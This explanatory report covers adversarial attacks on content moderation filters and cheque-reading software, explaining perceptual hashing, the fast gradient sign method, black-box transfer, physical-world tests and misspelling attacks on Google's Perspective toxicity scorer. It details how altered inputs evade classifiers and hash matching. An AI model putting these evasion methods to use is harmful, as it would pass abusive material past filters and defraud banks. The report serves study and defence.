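# Adversarial attacks on content moderation filters and cheque-reading systems

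## How moderation filters and cheque readers work, and how altered inputs mislead them

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning system err by giving it an input designed for that purpose. Researchers call this input an adversarial example. A perturbation is the change that turns an ordinary input into an adversarial example. People often do not notice the change in an altered picture. Sometimes the change is obvious, but the attacker can accept this because the material still serves its human audience.

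Since the mid-2010s, researchers have repeatedly suggested two criminal or abusive uses for adversarial attacks. One is to get banned material past a moderation filter, the software that decides whether an image, video or text breaks a platform's rules. The other is to make a bank's cheque-reading software record the wrong sum. Both kinds of software turn a picture into a decision and refer doubtful cases to people, but they use different steps, which affect which attacks could work.

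### An image on its way through a moderation filter

When a user uploads a photograph to a large social network, the first automatic check compares it with material already identified as illegal or banned. The platform does this using hashes, short codes that an algorithm computes from a file. In its technical paper *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), the United Kingdom's communications regulator, Ofcom, describes shared databases of hashes for child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and intimate images shared without consent. A platform can search such a database without holding the original pictures.

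An ordinary cryptographic hash would be of little use here because changing a single pixel produces a completely different code, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash gives similar codes to similar images, so it can still match an image that has been resized, converted to another file format or given a small logo. In Ofcom's simplified example, software turns the picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into a five-by-five grid. It averages the brightness within each square, then writes one digit if the square is brighter than the average of all the squares and the other digit if it is darker. The result is a string of 25 ones and zeros. To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their strings differ and declares a match if the count does not exceed a threshold.

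Working systems use longer codes and more complex calculations. PDQ, a hash function that Meta released publicly in 2019, produces a 256-bit code for each image. According to its specification, as quoted in documentation on pkg.go.dev, two images match when their codes differ in 31 bits or fewer. Two random codes would differ in about 128 bits. An evader therefore has to change a known image enough that its code differs from the stored one in more than 31 bits, but not so much that people no longer want to look at it.

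Hash matching compares whole pictures without identifying what they depict. Ofcom points out that two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two quite different photographs of the same hamburger should not. A newly made picture will not match any existing hash.

For new material, the platform relies on a classifier, a model that has learned from labelled examples to estimate how likely an item is to break a given rule. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech or graphic violence, and a second system that decides whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human reviewer. In the simplest arrangement, the second system applies thresholds to the model's score. A platform might delete anything above 0.95, send anything between 0.70 and 0.95 to a reviewer,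 and leave the rest alone (these numbers are invented, since platforms do not usually publish theirs). Altering an image to lower its score from 0.97 to 0.95 would then prevent automatic deletion, but the score would have to fall below 0.70 to avoid human review as well.

Human reviewers come last in moderation and see a small part of the content. Meta's *Detecting violations* reports over 15,000 reviewers worldwide, with software helping to decide what they look at first. The share of content that people review may be shrinking. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) describes moving more enforcement to newer AI systems once they have consistently outperformed the existing ones in tests, while people continue to make the most complex decisions and the final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts.

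### What a filter's mistakes cost

A filter can remove something harmless (a false positive) or pass something that breaks the rules (a false negative). Raising the score threshold for removal reduces false positives but increases false negatives. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It then raised the thresholds of its automated systems, among other changes, and says that it halved such mistakes in the United States. Over the same months, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook, which is its estimated share of content views, rose slightly from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed that rise to a spike in such posts in March, but it attributed a similar small rise in violent content partly to its work on reducing mistakes. A higher threshold also helps evaders, because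 they don't have to lower an image's score as much to get it past the filter.

The most recent figures, in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), put precision, the proportion of removals that were correct, at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Precision doesn't cover the content Meta missed. The nearest measure of that is prevalence, which on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026 was 0.07–0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity and 0.20–0.21% for violent and graphic content. Neither measure distinguishes images that someone altered to get past the software from unaltered images that it misclassified.

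Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that users produced on the two platforms that quarter. That rate could still mean up to a hundred million mistakes for every hundred billion items.

A wrong removal can cut a user off from a service or from advertising income, as Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) notes, while a missed detection leaves an intimate image in circulation and harms the person in it. Human review reduces wrong removals, but it can also delay removals. Ofcom's draft therefore allows less review where a provider has good grounds to trust its matches, and expects more where the provider has set its software to catch as much as possible or uses hashes that nobody has verified. In the system's own records, a successful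 evasion looks the same as an innocent upload. The draft says that proper quality assurance is likely to require people to look at content the software did not detect, such as items that users have reported.

### A cheque on its way through a bank

The sum on a cheque appears in both figures and words. The figures, which the writer adds for convenience, are called the courtesy amount, and the words are called the legal amount. BankersOnline's *Courtesy Amount Recognition (CAR)* (2025) explains that imaging software reads both to find discrepancies.

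Cheque-reading software works from an image of the cheque. In the United States, a law known as Check 21 took effect in 2004. NIST's *Current Bank Check Scanning Practices* (2012) summarises it as permitting banks to send each other electronic images of cheques instead of the paper. The image may come from a scanner at a branch or, in what is called remote deposit, from the customer's own phone. An older guide on BankersOnline says the Federal Reserve requires images that banks send through it to have a resolution of 200 to 240 dots per inch and to be in black and white, not greyscale. The Reserve Banks also run automatic checks for faults such as torn corners and skew. These checks test image quality, so a sharp, straight, complete image of a cheque passes them whatever sum the reading software later finds in it.

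The software cleans up the image before recognition. The system that Coelho, Batista and colleagues describe first replaces each pixel with the median of its three-by-three neighbourhood, which removes specks, and then stretches the contrast. Next it converts every pixel to pure black or pure white, a step called binarisation, and corrects any tilt. The simplest form of binarisation uses a single threshold. On a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white, every pixel below 128 becomes black and the rest become white, so pixels at 200 and 212 come out the same.

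The software then reads each amount separately. The system in *Reading Courtesy Amounts on Handwritten Paper Checks* splits the figures into single digits, converts them to a standard form and passes each one to a recogniser. Splitting them is the hard part, because handwritten digits touch, overlap and break, and a stroke from one can end up attached to its neighbour. A second model reads the amount in words, which is a different recognition problem.

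The system flags a cheque if the two readings of the amount disagree, or if they agree but the software has little confidence in them. The payments company InstaMed uses optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of writing into text or numbers. Its service returns each amount with its own confidence level, according to InstaMed's *eCheck OCR Analysis Response Data Fields*. Global Bank's *About CAR/LAR*, a help page for a Panamanian bank's cheque-scanning application, describes how that application uses such a score. The application cross-checks the two amounts and compares its certainty with a set threshold. If the threshold is 80, for example, a result that scores 80 or more goes straight into the amount field. A result between 70 and 79 also appears there, with a message telling the user to verify it. Below 70, the field stays blank and a person types in the amount.

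Cheque readers also make two kinds of error, which two United States patents from the early 1990s, both titled *Courtesy amount read and transaction balancing system*, call confusion and substitution. In a confusion error, the software cannot recognise a character. It signals the failure and an operator keys in the amount, which takes a little work. In a substitution error, the software mistakes one character for another and continues. These errors are harder to detect, and according to the later patent, finding and correcting one may cost far more than the transaction was worth. Handwriting recognition has improved enormously since then, but substitutions are still harder to catch. A cheque that the software cannot read goes to a person, so a fraudster gains nothing by making the image unreadable and instead needs a substitution that the software reports with confidence.

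### Why a small change can move a score so far

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the textbook account of adversarial examples. It starts with the simplest kind of classifier, a linear one, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and classifies the image by whether the total is above or below zero.

Take an image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, so 784 in all, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Say that a positive total means "7" and a negative one means "3", and that this image scores 0.6, a fairly comfortable 7. Let the weights have an average absolute size of 0.02. Now move every pixel by 0.05, a twentieth of the range, always in the direction that lowers the score: darker where the weight is positive, brighter where it is negative. Each pixel contributes on average 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001,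 which is next to nothing. But all 784 contributions point the same way, and together they come to

784 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.784.

The score falls from 0.6 to −0.184 and the 7 becomes a 3. (The sum assumes that every pixel has room to move; one that is already fully black cannot get darker.)

The direction of each pixel's change matters far more than its size. If someone moved each pixel by the same 0.05 but tossed a coin to choose brighter or darker, most of the contributions would cancel. With every weight exactly 0.02 in size, the typical shift would be 0.001 × √784 = 0.028, about 1/28 of the deliberate shift. This is why a classifier can classify grainy photographs correctly and still fail on a picture that looks cleaner.

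If an image has *n* pixels, the weights have average size *m* and each pixel changes by ε, the score shifts by ε*mn*. The same invisible change to each pixel therefore shifts the score more when the image has more pixels, provided the weights do not shrink as the image grows.

A neural network has no single fixed weight for each pixel, but at any given image one can calculate how its error would respond to a slight brightening of each pixel. The list of these responses is the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues put it in place of the weights, and the result is the fast gradient sign method:

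η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here *x* is the image, *y* its correct label, θ the network's internal parameters and *J* the measure of error that training reduces. The symbol ∇ₓ means the gradient with respect to the pixels. The sign function keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, and ε sets how much each pixel's value changes. The attacker adds the resulting perturbation, η, to *x*.

For a linear classifier, the formula gives the most damaging change possible at that ε. A model that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after a perturbation with ε = 0.25. At the same setting, a small neural network misread 89.4% of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Moving each pixel by a quarter of the range is a large change, but according to the paper, people can still read the digits without difficulty because they are almost pure black and white. With colour photographs,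 a much smaller step of 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time.

The linear explanation is at best incomplete for deep networks. Many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and follow a linear rule within each one. If near-linearity caused adversarial examples, an image and its adversarial version should usually lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that they lie in different regions, and that the output bends significantly more along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The formula still produces adversarial examples, but it is safest to treat the sum above as an illustration of how small effects add up.

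Binarisation removes most small changes before they can add up. If the 784-pixel example is binarised with a cut at 0.5, nearly all of the perturbation disappears, because a pixel that moves from 0.20 to 0.25 stays black. Only pixels within 0.05 of the cut can change. To alter a black-and-white image, an attacker has to flip whole pixels. Each flip shifts the score by a full weight, 0.02 on average, so overturning the margin of 0.6 would take 31 average flips, or fewer if some pixels carry heavy weights. The flips are also harder to hide. Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) observe in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* that a pixel that contrasts with its neighbours is highly visible, whereas a faint shift of colour is not. They still misled commercial cheque software in the laboratory, so binarisation makes attacks harder but does not rule them out.

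### What the attacker can see

The gradient formula contains θ, the model's parameters. An attacker who knows θ works in the white-box setting. One who can observe only the system's outputs works in the black-box setting, which is the usual situation for someone attacking a bank or a platform. Black-box access varies. Balkanski and colleagues assume that the attacker sees the software's confidence scores, which reveal much more than a bank's message that it has accepted a cheque.

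There are two broad ways to attack a system without the gradient. The first is to submit slightly different inputs, called queries, and compare the system's responses to estimate which changes help. Queries may cost money, and a long run of near-identical uploads is conspicuous. According to Ofcom's 2022 paper, operators can often detect attacks on hashing systems that run on their own servers, but countermeasures are considerably harder when the software runs on users' devices, where an attacker may be able to extract the hash function.

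The second way relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to mislead another. The attacker builds or downloads a substitute model, attacks it as a white box and tries the result on the real target. Goodfellow and colleagues measured transfer between two versions of a digit reader, one ordinary and one trained to resist attack. Examples made on the ordinary version fooled the resistant one 19.6% of the time, and examples made on the resistant version fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Both rates are well above the models' normal error of around 1%, but most of the examples still failed to transfer. The two models were also similar and performed the same task, whereas a platform's private classifier may resemble the substitute much less.

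*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much knowing an image hash helps an attacker. It reports attacks on eight machine-learning perceptual hashes, using three collections of images. An attack succeeded if an image that had matched its stored reference no longer matched after being altered. The success rate is therefore an evasion rate, the share of items that a filter flags in their original form but passes once someone has altered them. It averaged 98.6% when the attacker had full knowledge of the hash and 20.6% otherwise.

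Their defence brought the two figures down to 11.8% and 1.3%. One part compares many slightly noisy copies of the two images and takes the majority result. The other part adds a protective perturbation to each picture before its first publication, so it can help only with pictures the platform handles at that stage, which excludes abuse images made and circulated elsewhere. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only perturbations with a length of up to about 0.3, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the perturbation in the 784-pixel example has a length of 0.05 × 28 = 1.4, well outside the guarantee.

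Platforms therefore have a strong reason to keep their hash functions secret. Ofcom calls this a conundrum, because hashing resists attack best when every component is secret, but public scrutiny could reduce its ordinary errors and make the practice more acceptable. Ofcom's 2022 paper also cautioned that researchers had demonstrated these exploits in research settings, with little evidence on how far they would scale to systems in real use.

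### Any miss, or one particular sum

Moderation filters and cheque readers pose very different problems for an attacker. To evade a filter, the attacker only has to make it miss the banned photograph, and any kind of miss will do. The hash match fails whether the photograph's hash lands 40 bits from the stored one or 140, regardless of which bits differ, and the classifier can mistake the photograph for a beach or a bowl of fruit. The layers can make different mistakes, but the attacker must get past every layer that would otherwise catch the image. Defeating the hash doesn't help if the classifier then recognises the content.

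To change the amount a cheque reader reports, an attacker must usually make two independent models misread the cheque as the same wrong amount. Turning a cheque for $100 into one for $900, for example, requires one model to read "900" in the figures and the other to read "nine hundred" in the words, both with enough confidence to avoid referral. Random errors would rarely match. If each model were equally likely to return any of the 999 wrong whole-dollar sums between $1 and $1,000, the two would agree about once in a thousand attempts, and sometimes on a sum smaller than the true one. Real misreadings are less scattered, but Balkanski and colleagues describe a related difficulty. Cheque software returns only a short list of likely amounts for each field, and the two lists may share only the true sum, which leaves the attacker without an obvious wrong amount to aim for.

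The systems also handle uncertain cases differently. When a cheque reader has low confidence in its reading, the cheque goes to a person who can look at the handwriting, so an attack that only partly works leads to human review. When a post scores below a filter's lowest threshold, it goes up without review, and a person sees it only if a user reports it or it turns up in a sample. An attack on a filter therefore only has to push the score below that threshold.

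## From spam pictures to the proposed attacks on cheques and filters, 2004 to 2016

Two proposals in 2015 described how altered images could fool cheque readers and content filters. Email spammers had begun altering pictures to defeat text-recognition software years earlier, and banks had relied on a neural network to read cheque amounts since 1996.

### Image spam

Around 2004, spammers began moving their messages from the email body into attached pictures. Spam filters at the time relied largely on an email's text and could not read words in a picture. *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images* (Fumera, Pillai and Roli, 2006) described the trick as very recent. It proposed running OCR on the pictures and passing the recovered words to a text classifier.

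*Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection*, by Wang, Josephson and colleagues, reports that image spam rose from 10% to 35% of all spam during 2006. It puts all spam at about 80% of messages on the internet, which would make image spam more than a quarter of all email.

Early spam pictures contained clean, legible text. Filter makers responded with OCR and with hashes of known spam pictures. Spammers then tried to defeat OCR by borrowing from CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. They bent and rotated the text, used irregular lettering and added busy backgrounds. They also made every copy slightly different to defeat the hashes. Wang and colleagues found 17 kinds of variation in the spam they collected, from random dots and borders to a few changed bits that produced a new file with no visible difference. Spammers were already trying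 to get past both of the checks that social networks now run on pictures.

Wang and colleagues answered with something close to perceptual hashing. Their system reduced each picture to a list of measurements and flagged any new picture whose measurements were close enough to those of known spam. They used the distance from each spam picture to the nearest of 100,000 legitimate ones as the limit. They reported a false-positive rate below 0.001%.

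*Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images* (Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, 2007) provides the best measurement of how well the distortions worked. SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, adds up points from many rules and labels an email as spam if the total passes a threshold, normally 5. Its OCR module added 3 points if it found a listed keyword in an attached picture. The researchers took 1,779 real spam emails from their own mailboxes and replaced the pictures with generated ones that imitated three distortions common in real spam. The first speckled the text and background with random colours, the second shifted the letters up and down over random shapes, and the third cut through the letters with thin lines. They applied each distortion at ten strengths, all of which left the text legible to people.

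The OCR module caught every email when the picture was clean. At full strength, the speckling and the thin lines each reduced its detection rate to zero, while the shifted letters left it at about 66%. With its text classifier and internet-based checks switched on, SpamAssassin still caught 75–90% of the emails when the OCR module failed, because it could also judge the sender, the header and the rest of the message. On real image spam it caught over 80% without any OCR, and adding the module raised the figure by only 6%. Attacks that always evaded the OCR module therefore evaded the complete filter at most 25% of the time, so a laboratory result against a single model may overstate the threat to a whole system.

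Image spam is an early documented case of people altering images to defeat text recognition. It is also a confirmed use, since the spammers did it to make money. Researchers later proposed attacks that compute the alterations from a model's gradient, whereas spammers tried methods that had worked against OCR elsewhere. Spammers also made no attempt to hide the speckles they added, because recipients only needed to be able to read the advertisement.

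In *Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2007) proposed looking for the distortion instead of the words beneath it, reasoning that most image spam contained some distortion. An article published by the pattern-recognition association IAPR called the added noise "adversarial clutter". Image spam began to decline in mid-2007 and had almost disappeared by 2008, apart from a brief return in 2011. Better detection probably contributed, as did bandwidth, since pictures use more of it than text and a spammer could send fewer of them.

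### The cheque reader that banks installed in 1996

LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, described a cheque reader that the manufacturer NCR had built into its machines. Several banks across the United States had used it since June 1996. The paper gives the volume as several million cheques a day in its abstract but millions a month in its introduction.

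The system first looked for areas of the cheque that might contain the courtesy amount. It cut the ink in each area into pieces and considered every plausible way of grouping the pieces into characters. A neural network called LeNet-5 then compared each group with 95 printable characters and a class for rubbish, and gave each possible identification a penalty that was lower for a better match. The system discarded any string that could not be a sum of money and chose the remaining string with the lowest total penalty.

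The system decided whether to trust its answer by comparing the reading with the lowest penalty against all the alternatives. Suppose "$100" had a penalty of 1 and its closest rival, "$700", a penalty of 4 (both numbers are invented). The system would accept "$100". If someone altered the cheque so that both readings scored 2.5, there would be no clear winner and the system would reject the cheque. To get "$700" accepted, a fraudster would have had to push its penalty well below that of "$100".

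Banks had told the designers that an automatic reader would pay for itself once it read 50% of cheques correctly and less than 1% wrongly, with human operators handling the rest. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the new system read 82% correctly, rejected 17% and got 1% wrong. Its predecessor had managed 68%, 31% and 1% on the same cheques. All of the improvement came from cheques that no longer needed a person, and the error rate did not change. That rate is rough, because 1% of 646 is only six or seven cheques, and it does not cover handwritten ones. If the figure is right, the system would misread 10,000 of every million cheques even without an attack.

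This version read only the figures, for simplicity and speed, so a successful attack would have needed to cause one wrong reading instead of two that agreed.

Researchers studying adversarial examples often used MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels square, and a simplified version of LeNet-5. Cheques were a natural example for them to use, because a related network had earlier read real cheques. But the laboratory versions could only classify an image as a digit from 0 to 9. They could not reject an odd-looking character as invalid, and they did not have to find the amount, separate its digits or decide whether to refer the cheque to a person.

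### The first proposals, 2015

By 2015 researchers could compute a perturbation from a network's gradient, using the sign formula of Goodfellow and colleagues, and had begun to ask who might want to use one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) named content filters as a possible target in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They wrote that companies were using image classifiers to separate inappropriate from appropriate material, and text and image classifiers to pick out spam. Anyone who could make those classifiers err would profit by evading detection, and attackers were already doing this to older kinds of classifier.

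*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), which appeared in November 2015, seems to be the earliest paper to name cheque amounts as a target. Its list of possible attacks includes perturbing handwritten digits so that a network would "read a larger amount than written on the check". The abstract also mentions illegal content getting past filters, so the paper contains both of the misuse cases that later authors kept repeating. Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) set out to test the idea that someone could alter the digits on a cheque in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*. They drew their account of the threat from the November 2015 paper and another from February 2016, which introduces the danger with malware and self-driving cars.

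Papernot and colleagues drew their evidence from single digits and did not test a cheque or a platform's filter in either paper. In the *Limitations* experiments, they calculated how much brightening each pixel would raise the network's score for a digit of their choice and lower its scores for the other nine. They set the most useful pair of pixels to full brightness, then repeated both steps until the network gave the digit they wanted or they had changed too much of the picture. Of 270,000 attempts on a LeNet, 97.10% succeeded, changing 32 of the 784 pixels on average.

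Ones, sevens and nines were easy to turn into other digits, and zeros, eights and nines were easy to produce, so changing a 1 into a 9 to raise a cheque's amount was probably one of the easier alterations. But bright specks added to a dark background are easy to see. The researchers showed pictures to 349 people online and asked whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. People named 95.3% of unaltered digits correctly, and about 90% of altered digits as long as no more than about 14% of the pixels had changed. The researchers didn't ask whether the pictures looked tampered with, which is what would matter to a bank clerk.

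Papernot and colleagues had brought up cheques to motivate a defence called defensive distillation, which trains a network on the graded probabilities from an earlier network instead of on plain right answers. This flattens the network's response to small changes and so shrinks the gradients that an attacker follows. On digits, it cut the success rate of their own attack from 95.89% to 0.45%. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later reported attacks that defeated it, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

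Another objection to the proposals was that outsiders cannot see inside a bank's or a platform's model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) addressed this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, the other paper that Graese and colleagues drew on. They trained a substitute using only the labels that a remote classifier returned to their queries, then relied on examples that fooled the substitute to fool the remote classifier too. Classifiers hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misread 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of these examples, respectively. The experiment showed that secrecy alone is weak protection. However, the services had trained these classifiers for the researchers' own accounts, so the experiment did not test the companies' own moderation filters or any bank's software.

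### "An academic curiosity"

Graese and colleagues thought the alarm was misplaced, at least for text. A real cheque reaches the software through a scanner or camera, which never reproduces every pixel exactly. They reasoned that this should spoil any attack that depends on precise pixel values, even without a special defence.

The researchers used a LeNet that read 98.96% of ordinary MNIST digits correctly, and two sets of 10,000 altered digits that it always misread. One set came from the fast gradient sign method and the other from a variant, the fast gradient value method, which changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient and whose changes are harder for people to notice. To see what scanning does, they printed an image, scanned it and compared the two. They then simulated the differences in software: a shift of one pixel, some noise, a slight blur, and a crop followed by resizing.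 They separately tested binarisation and combining the answers from five slightly different crops of the picture, both of which recognition systems often do anyway.

| Treatment before reading | Ordinary digits read correctly | Altered digits, gradient sign | Altered digits, gradient value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.96% | 0% | 0% |
| Shift by one pixel | 94.95% | 65.29% | 68.26% |
| Noise | 98.95% | 28.41% | 57.84% |
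| Blur | 98.70% | 58.60% | 64.77% |
| Crop and resize | 98.35% | 78.28% | 76.16% |
| All four combined (simulated capture) | 97.66% | 79.68% | 71.29% |
| Five crops, answers combined | 98.67% | 90.94% | 81.66% |
| Binarisation | 98.76% | 99.24% | 99.24% |

The differences between the rows make sense because, in the gradient sign set, each pixel's change is matched to the weight the network applies at that position. Shifting the picture by one pixel lines each change up with a neighbouring pixel's weight instead, so much of the effect is lost. Random noise leaves the changes in place and largely cancels itself out, so it rescued only 28.41% of that set.

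Binarisation did best by far, in effect removing the perturbation. The network misread 76 of the 10,000 gradient sign digits after binarisation, compared with 124 of the 10,000 ordinary digits after the same treatment. The attacked digits did slightly better, probably because an attack normally starts from a digit that the network can read.

Graese and colleagues concluded from these results that adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat" for text and "are not a problem" for digits on cheques.

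### How far the conclusion holds

The altered digits were about as fragile as altered digits can be. Rozsa, Boult and a colleague had made them for an earlier paper, increasing the strength of each gradient sign perturbation only until the network erred. Every example therefore sat just past the point at which the network's answer changed.

The imaginary digit reader from the account of the gradient sign formula shows how much this matters. It gives a picture of a 7 a score of 0.6 and reads any negative score as a 3. The score falls by 15.68 × ε when an attacker changes every pixel by ε in the worst direction. An attacker who raises ε in steps of 0.01 first succeeds at 0.04, where the score is 0.6 − 0.627 = −0.027. Random changes of 0.05 to each pixel typically move the score by 0.028, so they would restore the right answer about one time in six. At ε = 0.10, the score would be −0.968, and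 the same random changes would have to move it by about 35 times the typical amount to undo the attack.

An attacker who expects a scanner has good reason to make the perturbation larger than necessary, and can also account for the scanner's distortions when computing it. The attacks tested did neither, yet about one in five of the gradient sign digits survived simulated capture. The 79.68% and 90.94% figures are therefore best read as results against an attacker who did not plan for a scanner.

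Graese and colleagues argued that people would notice stronger perturbations. A perturbation of ε = 0.20 changes pixels by 51 grey levels out of 255, and by their account a person comparing two pictures can see a difference of 5 to 10. But a person may never look at a cheque that the software reads with confidence.

The binarisation result is much more robust, because an attacker gains nothing by strengthening the same faint changes until the changes approach half the brightness range. But in the *Limitations* experiments, Papernot and colleagues had set whole pixels to full brightness, and Graese and colleagues conceded that binarisation alone might not stop such changes. They expected the speck removal that usually accompanies binarisation to remove most of the noise, but did not test this. A changed pixel on the edge of a pen stroke is harder to remove than a speck in open background,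 because it looks like part of the stroke. Balkanski and colleagues later designed attacks specifically for black-and-white images.

After the researchers trained the network further on a mixture of clean and distorted digits, it read 56.93% of the gradient sign examples correctly with no treatment. This result is also less reassuring than it looks, because those examples had been aimed at the old network. An attacker with access to the retrained network could make new examples for it.

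### Printed and photographed

A few months earlier, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) had investigated the same question with a real printer and camera in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They altered colour photographs to mislead Inception v3, an image classifier whose inner workings they knew in full. They printed the results on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone in ordinary indoor light, without carefully controlling the angle or distance. Graese and colleagues do not cite this paper.

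Kurakin and colleagues compared three methods. The "fast" method applies the gradient sign formula once. The basic iterative method takes many small steps and recalculates after each. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the answer that the classifier rates least probable for the picture. In all three, ε limits how much any pixel's value may change on a scale of 0 to 255. Even at 16, the highest setting they printed, the change looks like faint noise at most.

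Their "destruction rate" measures how often printing and photographing an altered picture undoes the attack. It is the share of pictures read correctly before alteration and wrongly afterwards that the classifier reads correctly again once they are printed and photographed. If 40 altered pictures fooled the classifier on screen and 5 of them no longer did so after printing and photographing, the rate is 12.5%. The results below are for randomly chosen pictures, 102 for each combination of method and strength.

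| Method and strength | Unaltered pictures read correctly, photographed | Altered pictures read correctly, on screen | Altered pictures read correctly, photographed | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, ε = 16 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Fast, ε = 2 | 65.7% | 35.3% | 54.5% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative, ε = 16 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least likely class, ε = 16 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |
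| Least likely class, ε = 4 | 76.8% | 9.8% | 75.8% | 90.3% |

At the fast method's strongest setting, the classifier misread nearly two-thirds of the photographed pictures. It also misread a fifth of the unaltered ones, so the attack accounts for about 43 percentage points of the error rate. An attacker who can choose the picture does better. When the researchers kept only pictures that had already fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence, it correctly read 5.1% of those altered by the fast method after they were photographed.

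The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Graese and colleagues also ran their simulated capture on 15,000 altered colour photographs, and the classifier GoogLeNet then read 63% of them correctly. Kurakin and colleagues' destruction rate for the weakest fast perturbation was 61.1%. The classifiers and distortions were different, so the match may be partly luck, but one would expect it if perturbations just large enough to fool a classifier behave like weak ones. Only 12.5% of the fast attacks failed at full strength, so the outcome on colour pictures depended heavily on the strength of the perturbation.

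The least-likely-class rows are more relevant to cheques, because a fraudster needs a particular wrong reading. The method designed to produce a particular answer was almost perfect on screen but mostly failed on paper. Choosing pictures that fooled the classifier confidently raised the destruction rate at ε = 16 from 72.2% to 87.5%. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that such attacks reach high confidence through fine adjustments between pixels, which the camera then destroys. The comparison with cheques is imperfect, because the least likely of a thousand kinds of object is a more distant target than one digit out of ten. The method that survived best was cruder and designed only to cause a mistake of any kind, which is enough to evade a moderation filter.

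Kurakin and colleagues did not account for the printer or camera when they computed their perturbations, so they regarded their success rates as a lower bound. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) supports this view. Its experiments followed their set-up with a newer phone and found that printing destroyed the perturbations from ordinary digital attacks, including the fast method. But when the attack's calculation took the whole process into account, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Conditions in the original tests were favourable, however. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cautions that the printed pictures seemed to work only when directly in front of the camera, with little variation in light, distance or angle.

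### Images that never meet a scanner

An evader can upload an image file without printing or photographing it, so a moderation filter receives the pixels the evader chose, apart from any resizing or compression by the platform. Kurakin and colleagues tested some changes of that sort. Altering brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80–90% of the attacks made in small steps, but the fast method was again the most resistant, and no treatment stopped every attack.

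Graese and colleagues accepted in their closing paragraph that the protection physical capture provides does not apply when someone tries to get past an image filter or change the amount deposited in their own account, because in both cases the image comes directly from the attacker. Those are the two misuse cases Papernot and colleagues had proposed, so the 79.68% figure has little bearing on either.

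The bank's software can binarise an image after it arrives, however the customer produced it, so binarisation would still protect a remote deposit against faint changes of grey. A moderation filter cannot use this defence, because it has to judge photographs in colour and would lose much of the information it needs by reducing them to black and white.

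## Tests of commercial moderation services, 2017 to 2022

By early 2017 a website could send a comment or a picture to a remote service run by Google or another company and get back a score or a list of labels, instead of building its own moderation software. Some of these services had public demonstration pages, so researchers could test a working product through a web browser. Papernot and colleagues had earlier attacked remote classifiers made for their own accounts, but the tests that began in 2017 targeted services that outside websites could use.

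### Misspelt insults

Google and its offshoot Jigsaw released Perspective in February 2017. The service scores how toxic a comment is, where toxic means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. They trained it on comments that panels of ten people had rated. The New York Times planned to use it to pick out abusive comments for human moderators.

That same month, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues altered nine insulting example sentences from the API's demonstration page in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). They misspelt the insults or broke them up with dots or spaces, but a person could still read them easily. The sentences' toxicity scores fell from between 79% and 91% to between 2% and 20%. Adding one dot in the middle of "stupid" lowered one sentence's score from 86% to 2%.

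Perspective only supplies a score, so the evasion rate depends on the threshold a website chooses. For example, a website that flagged everything scoring above 50% would have caught all nine originals and none of the altered versions, an evasion rate of 100% on a very small sample.

Perspective gave most random or misspelt words a score of 34%. It was fairly robust to random changes to toxic words, so an attacker had to try several misspellings to find one that worked. But a change that worked on a word in one sentence usually worked on the same word in another, so an attacker could build a dictionary of altered insults and reuse them without further testing.

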